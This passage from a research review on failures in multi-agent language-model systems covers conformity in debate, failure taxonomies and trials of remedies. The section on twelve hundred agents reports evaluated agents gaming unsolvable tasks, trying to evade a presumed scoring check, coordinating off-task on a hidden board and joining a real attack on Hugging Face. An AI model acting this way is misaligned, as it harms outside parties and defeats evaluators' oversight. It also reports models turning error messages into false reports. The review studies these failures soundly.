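None of the fourteen types specifically describes an agent giving up a right answer because its peers hold a wrong one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which peers' criticism suppressed a correct minority view. The case fit only under the broad heading of communication breakdown.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under a finer list of 26 labels. Sycophancy, refusal to revise and poor sharing of information are among the rarest. These low counts are weak evidence that agents seldom conform in practice, because transcripts include no reconsideration control. An annotator will also miss a withheld fact unless the transcript shows that the agent had it.

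Other collections contain different failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) studies problems that developers report on GitHub when building and maintaining agent software, and finds that 63% of the episodes match none of the fourteen types. That share depends on how one matches the two lists of failure types. When the researchers inspected 50 episodes individually, they found no counterpart for 39, whereas matching by type had implied 33. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that belong to different owners and keep their own records. Its list omits repeated steps, lost context and restarted conversations because these failures presuppose a process that all the agents share.

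### Causes assigned afterwards

Labelling a failure is easier than identifying its cause. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators sorted the main failure in each transcript into one of four categories, with an agreement of kappa = 0.62. All three picked the same step as the earliest point for a repair in 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. If a research agent passes on a wrong date and a reviewer accepts it, one annotator may blame the research agent and another the reviewer, since correcting either agent's mistake would have kept the error out of the report. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several annotators' judgments for each transcript, on the grounds that people can reasonably differ about what the agents should have done.

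Using models as annotators does not remove the problem. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final response and the correct answer, and they disagreed about the cause of failure. Two people checked 45 of the transcripts that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled in *MASIF* and found 21 failures that it had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both, so there were probably more that nobody found.

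### An error message that lost its cause

Software logs can support firmer conclusions, because an investigator can follow one piece of data from program to program. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, did this for a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner. Wu, who built and runs the system, described 22 incidents from eight weeks. In each, the system failed for a time while its automatic checks reported nothing wrong.

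An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The backup model provider had run out of free quota, and its reply gave that reason. Three ordinary programs, with no language model involved, lost the reason before the alert reached the owner. The first wrapped the reply in a general error, the second did not read the text inside, and the third kept only the code and its standard phrase.

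In a separate incident, a model invented a crisis from error messages. A nightly job has a model go through about 290 notes in pieces and then asks for connections between the results. A malformed character cut one request short and caused an error, and a logging mistake saved the error text in place of the results. The model that looked for connections received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis out as a routine digest.

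The same thing happened with true text that had lost its label. The system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received the follow-up task and told him to change a security setting. Another job gave a model a list of relevant research papers, and the model announced that the owner's project had just been released.

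Wu counts four such fabrications and writes that the model behaved as trained in all of them. That is true of only three. In the other, the model call had failed and a simple backup program filled the report with leftover headings.

People found about 70% of the incidents by reading the output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once did not count as an incident. The record also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude also drafted the paper. The record is good evidence that a model can turn an error message into a false report, but it cannot show how often this happens in other systems.

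### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

A much larger record comes from a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart, but some of them found a place where they could leave each other messages. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined a real attack on Hugging Face.

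Much of this activity rested on a false claim about scoring. Many agents had been given tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. They believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so hundreds of them looked for ways around this check. OpenAI's scoring included no such check, and the answers would have passed.

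Agents passed this claim on in their messages, and one told its successor that the scoring was strict. But the claim came from a published paper about the test that agents had also read, so copies of the same model could have made the same mistake independently. The belief was also hard to correct, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, and it could not easily report whether the answer had passed.

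Agents corrected some claims that they could regularly check against evidence. Their working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and they first blamed memory errors. They dropped that explanation when other agents reported restarts with little memory in use. When one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data and called on others to prepare, the others soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong. But another agent's forecast led several agents to bring their plans forward, and no restart came at the predicted time.

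Agents also took over each other's work and plans. The successor received its predecessor's notes and decided that it did not need to inspect a piece of code, because its predecessor had noted that this was done. It then became a main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this successor.

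Some agents gave way under pressure. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to postpone it. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the first agent cited "continuity and fairness" and decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. Agreement could also be merely apparent. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as consent.

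### Why so many joined

Among 533 agents already active on the board, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a message reporting a first success. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR had a model classify the reasons they gave in their transcripts, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
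| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Nearly all the agents thus had a reason for joining the attack that related to their own tasks, and this reason came partly from the false belief about the scoring. But their reasoning often did not explain how the attack would help. The classification has no label for agents that joined because others had, so it cannot measure conformity. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators describe one that refused to take part for that reason.

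The logs do not show whether agents behaved alike because of the messages or because of what they had in common. About 95% of them ran on the same unreleased research model, and the transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison with agents that never found it. The spread of personal mailboxes on the board is an example of the problem. One agent created a mailbox that nobody used. Five hours later, another agent created its own, apparently without knowing of the first. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. Someone who saw only the growing number of mailboxes would have attributed all of them to imitation.

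Obedience may also explain part of the uptake. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. METR reports that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators did not check its classification of the reasons in detail.

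### Agents on a public forum

Moltbook is a discussion site similar to Reddit where AI agents write the posts and replies. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month. Threads that began with hostile posts had more conflict in the replies, though agents usually withdrew from a quarrel instead of escalating it. After one of their posts received many votes, agents posted more, and their posts moved away from the character in their profiles. Agents also adopted each community's habits and objected when others broke them.

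*MoltNet* describes the spread of conflict as contagion, but a provocative subject could produce both the hostile opening and the hostile replies. To distinguish contagion from the effect of the subject, an experiment would need to randomly assign hostile or neutral openings to conversations on similar subjects.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) did intervene, by publishing 45 posts on Moltbook that asked agents to name the site's most influential accounts or most notable posts. Only one drew replies that pointed to real accounts or posts. Moltbook therefore seems to have had no widely recognised leaders, unlike the July message board, which had coordinators. The test does not measure whether one agent's post changes the next agent's reply.

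These studies may also partly measure human behaviour. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that one cannot tell from public posts how much people prompted the agents that wrote them. If an owner told an agent to reply to a hostile post with hostility, the influence passed through a person, but the forum's records would look the same as if the agent had done so unprompted.

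## Trials of remedies

A remedy for conformity has to stop agents from giving up right answers while still letting them give up wrong ones. Researchers have tried training agents, changing what agents learn about each other, overruling the vote, and adding questions when one agent hands work to another. All the trials have a baseline, and all except the trial of hand-over questions report changes for the worse as well as for the better.

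### Why stubbornness is not enough

Suppose 200 agents each disagree with a peer. Half hold the right answer and read an argument for a wrong one, and the other half hold a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one. Without a remedy, 40 of the right agents and 60 of the wrong ones switch, so 120 agents end up right.

A developer now makes the agents more stubborn, so that half of those that would have switched keep their answers. If the method affects right and wrong agents equally, it prevents 20 switches from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, leaving 110 agents right instead of 120. This would look like a success in a test that followed only the 100 agents that started out right, because switches from right to wrong fell by half.

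More generally, let $H$ be the number of harmful flips and $G$ the number of helpful ones without the remedy. If the remedy prevents a share $a$ of the harmful flips and loses a share $b$ of the helpful ones, the number of right agents changes by

$$aH - bG$$

In the example this is $0.5 \times 40 - 0.5 \times 60 = -10$. The same stubbornness would help a group in which harmful flips outnumber helpful ones. A remedy that improves on stubbornness in both kinds of group needs some information about which agents are right.

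### Training agents to resist and to accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) ran an early test of training models both to resist wrong arguments and to accept right ones. The models they used are now several generations old. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned a point if it contained the right answer, plus a point for each right answer in the branches that followed it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. One version learned only from cases of resisting a wrong argument, another only from cases of accepting a right one, and a third from an equal mix.

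In the test, a peer argued against a right answer in half of the conversations and against a wrong answer in the other half. The table gives the percentage of conversations in each half that ended with the right answer.

| Model and training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Trained only to resist | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Trained only to accept | 27.6 | 57.4 |
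| Trained on both | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Trained on both | 80.4 | 68.7 |

After resistance training, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 28 percentage points more of its right answers but accepted 40 points fewer corrections. The larger model accepted less than half as many corrections as before and kept no more of its right answers, perhaps because it learned in some training runs to refuse to answer questions. The mixed training improved both figures for both models. A third model, Mistral-7B, kept 53.0% of its right answers after mixed training, up from 25.3%, but accepted 59.2% of corrections, down from 65.6%.

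A test of resistance alone can hide this damage. When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to the 70-billion-parameter model's trivia answers, the untrained version's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The version trained only to resist lost 0.4 points, but it had started at 43.9%. The version trained on both stayed at about 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used several measurements to try to predict when a model trained both to resist and to accept persuasion would switch answers. The probabilities the model gave to the two competing answers were enough to predict 95.9% of its decisions. The confident tone of a message had no significant effect. The training therefore seems to teach a model to choose whichever answer it gives the higher probability, which works as long as its probabilities are good. It offers no protection against an error to which the model already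 gives a high probability.

Later training methods weight the two sides differently. Ju and colleagues' training against planted agents mainly taught resistance, while other researchers reward right answers and teach agents to say how sure they are.

### Stated confidence and varied first answers

In the counting model of debate, an agent's expected accuracy stays constant because right and wrong answers carry the same weight. If agents are more confident when they are right, and their peers give confident answers more weight, expected accuracy should rise. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for the counting model in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* and then try to train agents that meet the condition.

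Each agent in their debates gives its answer with a confidence from 0 to 10. Let $w$ be that confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Apart from scaling constants, the training reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 z + \lambda_2\bigl[z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)\bigr]$$

The first term rewards a right answer and the second rewards honestly stated confidence. For a wrong answer, the penalty is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$ at a confidence of 0.9 but only about $-0.9$ at 0.6.

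Their other remedy is to vary the answers that start the debate. Five copies of one model often begin with the same answer, so the researchers sampled ten answers and picked the five that included the most distinct ones. This adds variety without a second model, which Nilayam and colleagues had used.

The debates had five agents and five rounds, counting the independent first answers as a round. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the study's six question sets, calculated from the published results.

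| Method | Model calls per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Vote on five answers | 5 | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 25 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 30 | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 25 | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both remedies | 30 | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Varied first answers recovered the accuracy that ordinary debate had lost but did little better than a plain vote, and on MMLU as a whole they scored more than two points below the vote for both models. Combining the two remedies beat the vote on every dataset.

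The reported effect of variety on the first answers is also surprisingly large. For Qwen, the share of questions on which at least one of the five agents started with the right answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0%, while the average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both figures cover the same questions, about three quarters of the added answers must have been right, which is a high share for answers that a random set of five had missed.

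Part of the gain attributed to trained confidence may have other causes. When the researchers varied the first answers and trained models to pick the best one without the confidence reward, average accuracy was 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama. That leaves a gain of about two points for Qwen and one for Llama from confidence itself. The vote in the table uses answers from the untrained models, and a vote among the trained ones might do better.

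The evidence on flips is favourable but has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues started an ordinary debate and a debate with trained confidence from the same first answers, and the trained agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones. The trial did not include trained agents reconsidering alone, so the improvement may come partly from the agents getting better at checking their own work.

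### Hiding who gave which answer

In a standard debate prompt, an agent can see which earlier answer was its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed this information in *When Identity Skews Debate* by labeling the agent's own reply and its peer's "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order. The change needs no training or extra model calls.

In the main experiment, each of five copies of a model read one peer's response. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an agent took its peer's answer or kept its own when the two disagreed on a medical exam question.

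| Model | Took peer's answer, labels shown | Kept own, labels shown | Took peer's answer, labels hidden | Kept own, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 | 19.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 27.4 | 49.8 | 47.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 47.5 |

Showing the labels shifted agents toward their peers' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. One question was about a baby with persistent diarrhoea after a stomach infection, and a Llama agent had correctly answered that the baby was temporarily unable to digest milk sugar. With the labels shown, the agent repeated its correct reasoning, mentioned the other agent's opinion, and then switched to the wrong option. With the labels hidden, it compared the two explanations and kept its correct answer.

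An even split does not show that agents judged the answers on their merits. Identical copies are equally likely to be right, so an agent would take its peer's answer about half the time whether it chose at random or always picked the right answer. The rates of harmful and helpful flips can distinguish the two. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, hiding the labels cut the rate of harmful flips by 64.3% and the rate of helpful flips by only 14.9%. Hiding them therefore helped overall unless helpful flips had been more than four times as common as harmful ones, which is implausible for a model that had been taking its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements.

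Overall accuracy still stayed about the same in the three models where the researchers compared it. Choi and colleagues say this is expected, and prove that hiding the labels cannot raise expected accuracy in the counting model because doing so adds no evidence about the right answer. But that model also implies that harmful and helpful flips should fall by about the same proportion, and they did not. A simpler explanation is that copies of one language model seldom disagree, so better decisions in disagreements change average accuracy very little.

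Hiding labels could also conceal useful information about expertise. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles, hiding the labels cut the rate at which agents adopted a "Doctor" agent's answers from 52.2% to 34.8%, a drop of a third. The rate for a generic assistant fell by the same proportion. Both roles scored about 80% when answering alone, so the test could not measure what a group loses when a real expert's label is hidden.

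### Overturning a majority

The vote can also be changed after the agents have finished. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) individually answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and then debate for two rounds. Their final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those. Using the lone agent's answer on just those 175 would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

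The researchers trained a set of decision trees on 22 features of each debate to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The features include how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority kept its position, and whether it brought new arguments. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by rating the reasoning without access to the right answers. The rule reverses the vote only if the estimated probability exceeds a threshold. The net gain is the number of correct reversals minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions, 1,754.

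| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Share correct (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse every split vote | 175 | 511 | 25.5 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7 | −1.37 |
| Trained rule | 39 | 9 | 81.2 | +1.71 |

The rule recovered 22% of the right answers that the vote had lost, but overturned nine right votes. GPT-4o recovered 40%, but made more right votes wrong than wrong votes right. He et al. attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the debating models. The rule's greater caution may explain the difference just as well. It reversed only 48 of the 686 split votes, while GPT-4o reversed 164, and nobody tested a version of GPT-4o that intervened only when it was very sure.

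The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored the rule on. They acknowledge that this risks overfitting. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points, but it was also chosen using the scored data. Repeating the training with 20 random seeds gave gains of 1.31 to 2.00 points, but this does not address the overfitting risk because the questions stayed the same.

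The baseline is also weak. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test where the rule gained most (8 points), the vote after debate was right on only 70.8% of questions. In another study, GPT-4o-mini scored 89.5% on GSM8K with one call. Either the sample was unusually hard or the debates lowered accuracy. If the debates lowered accuracy, the rule may partly be restoring answers that a vote before the debate would have got right. He et al. do not report that earlier vote.

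Such a rule needs votes that are still split. The agents in its trial were prompted to play different characters, one of them told to resist conformity, and 39% of the debates ended in disagreement. Shu's panel was nearly always unanimous after one exchange, so the rule would have had almost no disagreement to act on there unless it was applied before the agents read each other's answers.

### Asking before work is passed on

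A pipeline often has no vote to correct, and any message can introduce an error. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask, and what to say. AgentAsk requests whatever is missing or unclear, whereas software that tracks the origin of claims will block or rewrite a suspect message.

The researchers labelled errors in 824 logs. In 36.8% the message contained a wrong intermediate result, in 29.1% it left out a needed detail, in 27.3% it was unclear what a name or value referred to, and in 6.8% the agent was unsuited to the job. They then trained AgentAsk to ask questions, first on examples written by a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning. It earned a point if its question left nothing more to ask and lost one if it had to ask again. It was also penalised for asking often.

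The AgentAsk paper tested its question-asking method in four existing agent frameworks running on GPT-4o-mini, on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy was 78.5–80.0% without the method and rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points with it. The paper's headline figure of "up to 4.69%" comes from using GPT-5 to ask the questions. On GSM8K with one framework, AgentAsk added 4.9% to the cost and 8% to the running time, while GPT-5 added 34% and 29%.

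Lin and colleagues report that AgentAsk resolved 82.5% of the missing details and 75.4% of the wrong results with one question. But "resolved" means only that AgentAsk judged no further question necessary, so a fluent wrong reply would count. They did not measure how often a question turned a right result into a wrong one. They also had no control in which the sender just rechecked its work, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. The remedy depends on an agent that has the missing item and will send it, and the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiments often would not send what they had.

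### Cost compared with a vote

Hiding labels requires no extra calls in a group that is already debating. The overturning rule needs nine calls for the debate and, when the vote is split, at least one more for GPT-4o's ratings. Without those ratings, its gain falls only from 1.71 to 1.43 points. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' pairs need two to four calls per question, but the model must be trained first. Confidence training with varied first answers also requires training and uses 30 calls, six times as many as the five-answer vote, which it beat by about two points.

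None of these five studies compared its remedy with a majority vote among independent answers that used as many model calls. A larger vote improves accuracy on questions where the model leans toward the right answer and reduces it where the model leans toward a wrong one. Suppose a question has two options. If a model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 84.6% of the time. If the model picks the right option only 40% of the time, the same increase lowers the figure from 31.7% to 15.4%. To be worth using instead of a vote, debate has to do better on questions where the model leans the wrong way, by letting a correct minority persuade the rest. A remedy that only makes agents harder to persuade therefore gives up the main advantage debate could have over a vote.
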